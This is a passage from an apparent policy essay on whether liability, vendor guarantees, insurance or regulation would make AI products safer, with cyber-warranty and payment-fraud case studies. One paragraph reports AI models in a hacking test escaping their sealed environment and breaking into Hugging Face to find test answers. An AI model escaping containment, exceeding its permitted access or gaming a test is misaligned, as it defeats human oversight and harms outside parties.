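For AI products, the case for contract depends largely on whether customers can reject a liability cap and buy elsewhere. A government department may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a dental practice that finds much the same cap in every vendor's terms has to accept it or go without the product. Even customers with a choice rarely choose on safety alone. Levitin gives the example of Apple, which has reason to make its payment service more secure only as long as the extra security helps sell phones.

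### Guarantees as a signal

Levitin's objection is weaker against this part of the contract view, because a vendor can offer a guarantee without negotiating with anybody. The theory of guarantees starts with a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only one price for both, and sellers of good products may be unable to cover their higher costs. Bad products, or "lemons", then take over the market.

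Advertising may not help buyers tell good products from bad, because sellers of bad products can make the same claims. A warranty is harder to imitate because courts will enforce it and it costs more for a seller whose products fail more often (Wehrt 1998, *Warranties*). Michael Spence showed in 1977 how this could lead better firms to offer larger warranties, which would then signal quality.

Suppose two vendors sell AI bookkeeping tools that look alike. One tool fails 1% of its customers each year and the other fails 5%, and each failure costs the customer $1,000. A full loss guarantee would cost the first vendor $10 per customer each year and the second $50. Buyers think either tool is equally likely to be the safer one, so they expect to lose $30 a year without a guarantee and will pay $30 more a year to have one. The safer vendor would gain $20 per customer by offering the guarantee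 and the riskier vendor would lose $20, so only the safer vendor offers it, and buyers can tell the two apart.

Once they can, they know that the tool without a guarantee fails 5% of the time, and they may pay up to $50 more for the guaranteed one. The safer vendor could then gain up to $40 per customer. If that premium lasted, the riskier vendor could justify spending up to $40 per customer to become equally safe, the same amount the improvement would save in losses. A voluntary guarantee could therefore prevent losses as well as pay for them.

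Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a stronger result that needs only one seller. In Grossman's example, a seller who cannot lie offers a closed box that could contain up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. Buyers would be just as suspicious of a seller who offered less than a full warranty, so even the seller of a poor product would offer a full one.

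Spence's model requires buyers to know how warranties relate to quality across many sellers, while Grossman's requires them only to assume the worst of a seller who holds something back. Grossman's reasoning implies that a buyer should distrust any AI vendor that caps its guarantee, but it assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality. A bookkeeping tool makes more mistakes when a customer gives it muddled records, so even an excellent vendor has an honest reason to limit its guarantee. Wehrt notes that ordinary warranties often exclude aggressive use and neglected maintenance. A buyer who sees a partial guarantee therefore can't easily tell whether the vendor is worried about the product's quality or about how the customer will use it.

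### When the signal fails

The signal from the two bookkeeping vendors can easily become unreliable. In each row of this table, buyers pay $30 more for anything called a guarantee.

| What happens | Safer vendor's cost per customer | Safer vendor gains | Riskier vendor's cost per customer | Riskier vendor gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both vendors pay every loss | $10 | $20 | $50 | −$20 |
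| Exclusions remove 90% of the losses | $1 | $29 | $5 | $25 |
| 60% of customers with a loss never claim | $4 | $26 | $20 | $10 |
| The riskier vendor closes before paying 60% of its claims | $10 | $20 | $20 | $10 |

Exclusions do the most damage because they let both vendors profit from a guarantee that covers very little. The safer vendor earns $9 more per customer than it would from a full guarantee. This happens only because buyers don't compare terms. If they did, they would pay about $3 for cover that removes a tenth of their expected loss, and the riskier vendor would again lose money by offering it.

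*Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982), written for the Federal Trade Commission, discusses the problem in the third row. Customers may forget they have a guarantee or decide that a small claim isn't worth the trouble, which makes a bad product cheaper to guarantee.

The risk that a vendor shuts down may matter more for AI than for most goods, because a single faulty update can bring claims from every user at once. A young company could collect its $30 premiums for several years and then close when those claims arrived. An insurer backing the guarantee would reduce this risk.

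Buyers' mistaken beliefs can also stop guarantees from signalling safety. Spence showed that in a competitive market no firm will offer warranties if buyers underestimate how often products fail and don't mind risk for its own sake. If buyers of the bookkeeping tools thought failures were a third as common as they are, they would pay only $10 more for a guarantee, so the safer vendor would gain nothing by offering one. Wehrt would let safer firms correct buyers' beliefs through comparative advertising, which he expects to cost society less than compulsory warranties or disclosure.

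A generous guarantee can lose money even when buyers are well informed, because it attracts the customers most likely to claim. If the safer vendor's new customers had unusually complicated accounts and suffered failures four times as often, its guarantee would cost $40 per customer, more than a $30 premium would cover.

### Cyber warranties

Security software is a practical test of the theory. Its buyers can't easily see whether a product works, and some vendors have promised to pay when it doesn't. The founder of one such vendor, WhiteHat Security, complains in Dark Reading's *Cyber Warranties* that the field is "full of snake oil and lies and deceptions". In 2014 WhiteHat announced what *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) identifies as the first cyber warranty. If hackers broke into a customer's systems, WhiteHat would refund the customer's fees and pay the first $250,000 of the costs.

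In *Cyber warranties* (2020), Woods and Moore examined how much warranties on security products were worth. They found 15 through a search engine and read the contracts, or detailed descriptions where the contracts were not public. Ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. Under those terms, a company whose faulty firewall let in a thief could get a new firewall, but nothing for the stolen data.

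The other five covered the consequences of an attack, up to limits of $10,000 to $5 million depending on the customer's size. Four paid for things like investigators and letters to affected customers, and one paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties.

The exclusions varied widely. A backup company would not pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen credentials. A company that reviewed source code covered only attacks through publicly known vulnerabilities, which Woods and Moore thought reasonable. They were less impressed by a monitoring company that covered only "advanced persistent threats", meaning sustained attacks by skilled groups, since ordinary attacks are much more common and presumably easier to detect. Most contracts also required the customer to meet conditions such as maintaining the product properly, without defining what that involved.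 One vendor insisted on controlling the product's security settings itself.

Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties shifted too little risk to fix the market, and that buyers could not compare them. They still saw some value in the fine print, because a vendor that has to list what it won't pay for finds it harder to exaggerate what its product does. They did not study prices, so they could not rule out that vendors of weak products charged more to cover their warranty costs.

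Woods later found some evidence for the signalling theory. He collected about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices on a network. The five products sold with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, against 4.46 for the rest. But customers also rate things like service, and they can rarely tell how many attacks a product stopped. The comparison also doesn't show that offering a warranty made any vendor improve its product.

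Payout records are just as hard to interpret. According to Coalition, a cyber insurer, the large security vendor CrowdStrike said in 2022 that it had paid no claims in the four years since it announced its warranty. An excellent product would have the same record, but Coalition takes it as proof that such warranties are largely marketing. As an insurer, Coalition has an interest in saying so.

By 2023 Woods, who worked for Coalition as well as the University of Edinburgh, had identified only 14 publicly announced warranties that covered security incidents. Even in the part of the market where warranties were most common, products with one accounted for just 22.8 per cent of ratings. He found no security warranties on software that wasn't itself a security product, and most AI products fall into that category. Woods doubted that voluntary offers alone would change much. He suggested that governments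 could take warranties into account when they buy software, which would encourage vendors to offer them without a liability law. British banks' refunds to scam victims began under a voluntary code, before regulators made them compulsory.

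## The case for rules over guarantees and insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff (2025) conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to bring large changes in how AI companies audit, test and protect their systems. The cases for liability and for contract both assume that a firm will try to prevent losses it has to pay for. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that this will hold for AI, because a firm can buy insurance and have the insurer pay instead.

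They were arguing against laws that would make AI companies liable for harm, such as SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But a deployer that promised refunds voluntarily could insure against the cost in the same way, so the argument applies to loss guarantees too.

### What insurance does to the incentive

A company that becomes liable for AI losses will probably insure against them. The insurer then pays for the losses, but the company still has a reason to prevent them if a safer product earns it a lower premium, or if the insurer requires certain precautions for coverage. Insurers therefore have to judge how risky each customer is and know which precautions work, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to do both badly.

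In the shopping agent example, 10,000 users lose a total of $100,000 a year to bad purchases, and a $30,000 safeguard would cut those losses to $40,000. Suppose the deployer guarantees every purchase and insures the whole guarantee, and the insurer starts from a premium equal to the expected losses.

| How the insurer sets the premium | Deployer's yearly cost without the safeguard | Deployer's yearly cost with it | Buys it? |
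| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks for the safeguard and prices it fully | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Gives a 10% discount for it | $100,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Looks only at revenue and industry | $100,000 | $130,000 | No |

In the last row, the deployer has promised full refunds and has no financial reason to prevent any bad purchase. Users get their money back, but the bad purchases continue.

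The example is a little unfair to insurers. An insurer that paid 50 claims a year would notice if the number fell to 20, and would probably cut the premium at renewal. Crude pricing is mostly a problem for rare, large losses, because an insurer can learn little about how careful a company is from a few years without one.

### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have already had a chance to improve security by selling insurance against hacking. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when thieves had stolen their data, and many of the people notified sued. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers began to cover these costs, and later added coverage for ransomware and other attacks.

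In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to grow the market for cybersecurity insurance. Supporters hoped insurance would improve computer security as it had improved fire safety, where people install sprinklers to get a policy. Insurers could use their claims data to see which precautions worked and reward them with discounts. They also revised their policies every year, while a government might take many years to pass one regulation.

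The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that very little of the rest happened. Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security did not lower a customer's premium. In a second essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that many insurers kept to questionnaires because a more intrusive check might have upset their clients.

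Insurers also learned less than they could have from the claims they paid. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff used the record in court. This may have saved the customer money in a lawsuit, but it kept the insurer from learning which safeguards fail. Insurers did not foresee the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

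Insurance may have made some attacks more likely. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in their longer study that insurers who routinely reimbursed ransoms may have helped finance the criminals, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

This is good evidence that insurers had weak tools and little incentive to improve them, but weaker evidence about the number of attacks. Neither essay compares the breach records of insured and uninsured companies, so we can't tell from this history how many attacks would have happened if nobody had sold the insurance.

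### What Schwarcz and Wolff want instead

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI failures to be harder to insure against than hacking. Companies rarely have to report AI failures. If a criminal uses an AI tool to write malware, the victim may never find out AI was involved. Experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Most companies also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

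They make exceptions for driverless cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may become frequent enough for insurers to learn from, and for narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance, which a few insurers have backed for years. But they count agents that place unwanted orders among the difficult risks, since insurers may never have many incidents to study. That may not hold if deployers offered guarantees, because users would have to report bad purchases to get refunds, and every claim would add to the record of incidents.

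Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests, instead of relying on liability. They welcomed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. The law caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

They concede that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. This matters because if nobody knows which precautions make an AI agent safe, a law can make every company adopt the wrong ones. The reporting they propose is easier to defend. It would help regulators and insurers find out what works, though it would not directly prevent losses.

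Rules can also take effect late. The detailed duties for high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. CSIS reports that the Union postponed them six days before they were due, to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### People who have no contract

Unlike a promise to customers, a safety rule can protect people who have never dealt with the company. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers there. They were in its systems for most of four days.

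Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little explicit leverage, as CSIS notes. It asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing to build defences for the wider community. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. A guarantee to every ChatGPT customer would not have paid Hugging Face anything, and the models weren't working for a customer at the time.

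An injured stranger can still sue, and the injurer's liability insurance may pay. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil describes harm to strangers as the main market failure in AI. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit from more capable systems, while most of the risk falls on people who had no say. Weil wants liability to correct this, but accepts that liability alone won't produce enough safety research, because everyone else shares the benefits of the research a company pays for.

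Competition doesn't protect outsiders either. Customers can leave a vendor whose agent keeps buying the wrong tickets, but the owner of a computer system that the agent damages was never a customer and has no business to take elsewhere. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that supervision by insurers can add most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less for small losses and for product failures that hurt customers.

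### Losses too large to pay

Even when a firm is liable to strangers, they can't collect more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance this year of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected loss is $500 million. If the accident happens, the firm pays its $1 billion and goes bankrupt, so its expected payment is at most $10 million. Its share of the loss, the *s* in the earlier formula, is therefore at most 2%, whatever the law or its contracts provide. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

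A safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would save society $250 million in expected losses but save the firm only $5 million, so the firm would refuse to spend $6 million on it. Another safeguard that left the chance at 1% but reduced the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion would be worth $400 million to everyone else and nothing to the firm, which would be bankrupt in either case. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people: once the damages exceed what the company and its insurer can pay, further harm no longer affects the company's finances.

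The firm won't solve this by insuring voluntarily, because full cover would cost at least $500 million a year and save it only $10 million in expected payments. It probably couldn't find an insurer anyway. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 0.6% of the loss in the example.

The largest AI companies are worth far more than $1 billion, but some of the disasters that people fear would cost more than even they could pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, since someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus. A small deployer could owe more than it can pay after an ordinary failure, such as a faulty update that leads to $20 million in refund claims.

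Two proposals try to keep liability working beyond this limit. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked, while the company can still pay. In the example, if the company could expect one such accident a year, the punitive damages would have to be about $500 million. If it could expect one every ten years, they would have to be $5 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. So the method works only if smaller accidents that reveal the risk of the large one happen often enough.

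The Oxford post proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what one of them can pay. Each would then have a financial reason to watch the others.

A direct safety rule can require the $6 million safeguard no matter how little the firm owns. But fines alone wouldn't be enough to enforce it, because a firm that can't pay damages can't pay a large fine either. The regulator would need the power to inspect the system or stop its release.

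### Insurers as private regulators

Other scholars think insurers can do much of this supervision. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that an insurer does some of a regulator's work, because it must estimate harm and decide which safety measures are worth having, and some of a court's, because it must verify losses and work out who caused them. It can inspect its customers, make precautions a condition of cover, refuse claims from customers who didn't take them, and pay for research.

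An insurer can also cover only part of a loss. Suppose the shopping agent's insurer can't tell whether the deployer has the safeguard, so it covers only 40% of each refund for a fixed premium of $40,000, and the deployer pays the other 60%. Buying the safeguard would raise the deployer's spending by $30,000 and lower its share of the refunds by $36,000, so the deployer would buy it. This answers part of Schwarcz and Wolff's objection, but it gives the deployer less protection.

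Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI risks, replied directly to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He says that cyber insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on questionnaires, and that they agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* partly credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both pieces describe better precautions, but neither measures how many attacks they prevented.

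Trout also defends crude pricing. A premium based on a company's size and the scale of its product still rises as the company takes on more users, so it discourages risky expansion even if it doesn't reward care. This is Shavell's point about the amount of activity. But such a premium gives a company that expands anyway no added reason to buy a safeguard. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable despite its crude prices, which shows that insurers can estimate their total losses but not that they have reduced anyone's losses.

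The best historical evidence for private regulation comes from factories and nuclear power. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways in those two decades, so the insurers' work can't explain the whole fall.

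In the nuclear example, insurers had to price risk with hardly any data. By the 1970s they put the risk of a serious incident at about one in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be of the right order of magnitude. They had large sums at stake and so had reason to think hard about the risk. But they were dealing with about a hundred reactors under a single federal regulator, whereas CSIS points out that AI models are already part of millions of business processes.

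In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should only fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In comments to a California policy group in April 2025, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold wrote that insurance could encourage companies to measure risks better and adopt effective safety measures, but probably wouldn't work without liability. This is because a company that owes nothing for an accident has no reason to insure against it.

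The two sides are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Trout agrees that companies should have to disclose their safeguards, and doesn't expect the market to handle catastrophes unaided. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. If the industry won't form one, Trout would have the government require the companies to insure against catastrophes and bar them from using their own subsidiaries to do it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also favours compulsory insurance, because the organisations that certify AI systems have a reason to be lenient when the developers choose and pay them. Compulsory insurance is itself a rule, and a regulator would have to enforce it.

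### The AI insurance market in 2026

So far, insurers' most visible response to AI has been to exclude it from ordinary policies. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The law firm Honigman explains in *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* that the exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, went further and proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could then refuse to pay if someone suing the customer merely alleged that AI was involved.

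CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026. Insurers with approval might not use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, reports that insurers that cover hacking are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. It is still doubtful whether these policies cover some losses. Many are written for intrusions and unauthorised access, and there may have been neither if a company gave an agent access to its network and the agent exposed private data.

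The reasons for the exclusions resemble those Schwarcz and Wolff give. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. The problems included the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see which AI systems a customer uses or whether the controls it describes exist.

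CSIS says insurers regulate AI "by withdrawal", because many businesses avoid activities they can't insure. If fewer businesses used AI, there would be fewer AI losses, but no product would become safer. A company that kept using AI without insurance would again bear its own losses, up to the value of its assets, and so would have more reason to prevent them. But its victims would be worse off if it ran out of money.

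New policies are filling part of the gap. In November 2026, Cowbell, an American insurer, launched one for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. Its triggers include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent that pays suppliers misreads the approval records and pays some invoices twice. The policy may cover money the business loses this way, as well as claims by outsiders, including for bodily injury, so it can help compensate some of the people whom a guarantee to customers leaves out.

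Cowbell assesses how well a business monitors its AI agents, how much authority they have, and what controls govern them. These are sensible criteria, and an insurer that charged less for tighter controls would answer Schwarcz and Wolff's main objection. Bacudo's article gives no premiums or coverage limits, so it is hard to judge how much a careful business saves.

According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor wants to go beyond assessing its customers by monitoring every agent they run, blocking bad actions before they happen, and covering the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then gain directly from each loss it prevented, which is the incentive that the case for deployer guarantees relies on. But it had just raised $10 million, so it would need a bigger insurer's backing to cover a large failure.

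The limits on other new policies are modest for the same reason. According to CSIS, Armilla AI offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Those sums would cover most single mistakes by an agent, but not the disasters for which the judgment-proof problem is worst.

Some of the checks may also become mere paperwork. Insurers now ask for records of bias tests and procedures for human review of AI decisions. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, warns in Zorz (2026), *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, that an insurer can later treat such a disclosure as a warranty and use it to deny a claim. That gives a company a reason to follow the procedures it describes, but also to describe as little as possible.

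Warnings about a coming wave of claims should be treated with some caution. Reports in October 2026 that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over rogue AI agents go back to a Financial Times story, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised on 6 October in *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). According to the summary, insurers and their lawyers are studying whether insurers would have to pay if incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in led to lawsuits. Insurance executives also worry about suits against the heads of AI companies, whose legal costs could fall on the policies that companies buy to protect their directors. The summary mentions no claims that insurers have paid.

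An AIUC report from July 2026 estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that were not priced for it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, which AIUC sells. However, Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses.

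No insurer appears to have published figures showing that companies with AI insurance have fewer incidents than companies without it. Most of the policies are too new. A simple comparison could also mislead, since insurers try to pick careful customers, who would have had fewer incidents anyway. Claims files alone can't show whether insurance reduces incidents, because they leave out companies that never bought a policy. Compulsory incident reports would include those companies, which is a practical reason for the reporting rules that Schwarcz and Wolff want. CSIS, which is far more hopeful about insurance, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation.

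## Whether shifting losses reduced fraud at cash machines and shop tills

AI is too new for a good comparison between firms that pay for their customers' losses and firms that don't, but there are two from payments. One is between American and British cash machines around 1990, though the data are too thin to show which country had more fraud. The other is between American shops before and after October 2015, when the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. That change got shops to use new equipment quickly, but counterfeit fraud fell much less than the spread of the equipment would suggest.

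### American and British cash machines

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson compared how American and British banks treated customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal. He wrote that American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. (Under Regulation E, a bank can also refuse by proving that the customer authorised the withdrawal.) He wrote that British banks told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

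Anderson was not a neutral observer, because hundreds of British customers who were suing their banks in the High Court had hired Anderson as an expert. The research drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements from victims, and published literature. These sources are good evidence of how people rob cash machines, but they can't establish how much people steal, because customers who sue are not a representative sample.

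The research does explain how refusing refunds could lead to more fraud. Anderson estimated that if a bank with 50,000 staff issued cards and PINs through its branches, employees might steal them about twice a working day. Most such thefts led to withdrawals in the victim's own neighbourhood. British banks argued that a computer fault would have caused disputed withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home had to be the customer's fault. Dishonest employees therefore knew they would probably get away with it. The banks also kept no central records of complaints, so they couldn't look for patterns.

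The banks' public figures on errors were unreliable too. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. As the lawsuit went on, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, somebody who used a machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of suffering an error.

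In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), Anderson describes a police constable who came home from holiday to an empty account and complained about six withdrawals, worth £460, that he did not remember making. The bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank's programmers changed its live software as often as twice a week, and that nobody had investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The court convicted the constable anyway. If the bank had been required to refund all those customers, it would have had a reason to find out what was going wrong.

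### The missing fraud totals

British bankers said that paying every customer who complained would bring an "avalanche" of false claims. Anderson answered that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, a figure he took from a 1991 article by M. A. Wright in a trade bulletin. He does not explain how Wright arrived at it.

Wright's average loss of $15,000 a year is trivial for one bank, but the total across all banks could still be large compared with the fraud that the refund rule was supposed to reduce. Anderson says that Visa and Mastercard had about 10,000 member banks in the United States. If each lost $15,000, false claims would have cost $150 million a year. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Electronic Fund Transfer Fraud* (1985) put all American cash machine fraud at only $70 million to $100 million a year. The estimates are several years apart, so they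 don't contradict each other, and Wright's average may not have covered every small bank.

The Bureau's own estimate came from a pilot sample of 16 banks, all but one with deposits above $1 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fraudbusters’ Go After Illegal Use of ATMs*, most bankers disliked disclosing their losses, and in 1986 they were still quoting a 1983 Justice Department estimate of the same size.

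Even so, later writers made the comparison between the two countries sound more exact. The 1993 paper says only that the American rule had helped promote security technologies such as cryptography and video cameras. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson wrote that American banks "suffered much less fraud", citing the earlier survey. In 2025 Moore wrote that British banks had higher fraud losses per person, citing the 1993 paper, which gives no national total for either country.

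The claim may still be true. The Bureau's estimate works out at roughly 30 to 40 cents per American. Testing the claim would require a British figure for the same years and an adjustment for how often people in each country used the machines.

The banks' spending on security is just as hard to interpret. Anderson found that American banks spent less than British ones, even though they bore more of the losses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if paying for losses makes a firm more careful. British banks protected PINs with hardware security modules, sealed computers that keep the secret keys away from programmers, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson's explanation was that British banks wanted something to point to when they fought customers' claims. An American bank would get only the security benefit, and most American bankers did not think that was worth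 the price.

In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls that the difference still puzzled him in May 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the cause. On this view, the law protected British banks from the cost of fraud, so they became careless and fraud grew. *Information Security Economics* says only that this "may have been" the reason. Varian's explanation is plausible, but he was explaining facts that Anderson already had, so those facts can't also test it. Perhaps American banks spent less because they had less fraud for some other reason.

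The survey found that most frauds exploited mistakes in how banks set up and ran their systems. Very few involved the technical attacks that the expensive equipment was designed to stop. This is a good reason not to judge banks by their spending, because a bank that investigated complaints might have prevented more fraud than one that bought better encryption.

### How quickly American shops switched to chips

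The data on chip cards are much better. A magnetic stripe gives the same information at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate card. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copied data almost useless. Under the October 2015 rule, a shop had to pay for a counterfeit if it had no chip terminal and the customer's bank had issued a chip card. Otherwise the bank generally paid, as before.

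In a 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, the economist Fumiko Hayashi reports that the share of in-person credit and debit card transactions made with chips rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The debit figure excludes prepaid cards, for which the share reached 60%. The card industry drove the switch to chips in the United States, partly through the networks' rules on who paid for fraud, whereas governments had pushed for it in many other countries.

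Differences between types of shop suggest that liability mattered. For *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) collected data from firms that process card payments for merchants. Their figures for the first year after the change cover about 30% of Visa and Mastercard transactions outside the PIN networks.

| Type of merchant | Merchants' fraud losses per $1 million of stripe sales | Chip share of in-person sales |
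| --- | --- | --- |
| Department and clothing stores | $2,543 | 32% |
| Grocery and drug stores | $1,256 | 46% |
| Travel | $896 | 18% |
| Restaurants | $299 | 13% |
| Petrol stations (not yet covered by the change) | $529 | 1% |

A chip reader cost $500 to $1,000. A department store with one till and $1 million of stripe sales would recover that within five months, while a restaurant of the same size would need roughly two to three years. Restaurants were slower to switch, as one would expect if merchants were weighing the cost of a reader against the fraud they would have to pay for. Grocery stores fit this explanation less well, since they switched faster than department stores despite smaller losses. Petrol stations had a later deadline and had barely started, but card readers in fuel pumps are probably also harder to replace.

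Some merchants paid for fraud even though they had bought chip terminals. The terminals had to be certified before they could accept chips, and merchants, especially small and medium-sized ones, remained liable while they waited. Visa offered some relief from July 2016 by stopping banks from charging back counterfeit fraud of less than $25.

### Moving losses and reducing them

Economists usually measure card fraud in basis points, each equal to $1 of fraud in every $10,000 of sales. Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants' losses from in-person fraud rose from 1.02 basis points in the year to September 2014 to 6.88 in the year after the change. The total rate of fraud on stripe transactions did not rise over the same period, so most of the increase was money that banks would previously have lost.

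In the second year merchants lost 9.24 basis points on stripe transactions and 0.02 on chip transactions. Banks generally pay for fraud on chip transactions, so merchants' losses on them would be close to zero even if the chip did nothing. The difference therefore doesn't show that chips prevent nearly all fraud.

A fairer comparison includes everyone's losses. Federal Reserve figures for 2016, cited by Hayashi and colleagues, put credit card fraud at 12.2 basis points for chip transactions and 16.0 for stripe transactions. For debit cards, the rates were 2.71 for chip and 5.86 for stripe. The chip rate was therefore lower by about a quarter for credit cards and about half for debit cards. Some of that difference may reflect which shops had switched to chips, since thieves don't choose targets at random.

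Some fraud also seems to have moved to petrol stations, whose losses rose from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points even though their liability had not changed. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals may have been working harder to exploit the magnetic stripe before it disappeared. If fraud did move, shops that installed chip readers protected themselves partly at the expense of businesses that had not.

### Counterfeit cards on two kinds of debit network

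The longer record covers debit cards, which in the United States must work on at least two unaffiliated networks. A *single-message* network, such as STAR, NYCE or Pulse, uses one message both to approve a purchase and to collect the money. These networks grew out of cash machine networks and traditionally require a PIN. A *dual-message* network, such as Visa or Mastercard, uses one message to approve the purchase and another to collect the money. Dual-message networks traditionally relied on signatures but stopped requiring them in 2018.

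Hayashi calculated counterfeit fraud as a share of in-person debit card spending for each kind of network, and extended the figures to 2023 in a February 2026 Kansas City Fed briefing.

| Counterfeit fraud, in basis points | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-message networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Dual-message networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |

Over the whole period, counterfeit fraud fell by about a third on single-message networks and a ninth on dual-message networks. In 2017, chips seemed to have worked on dual-message networks and failed on single-message ones. By 2021 the opposite seemed true, and by 2023 both trends had reversed again. In Australia and France, the counterfeit fraud rate was around 0.1 basis points in 2021.

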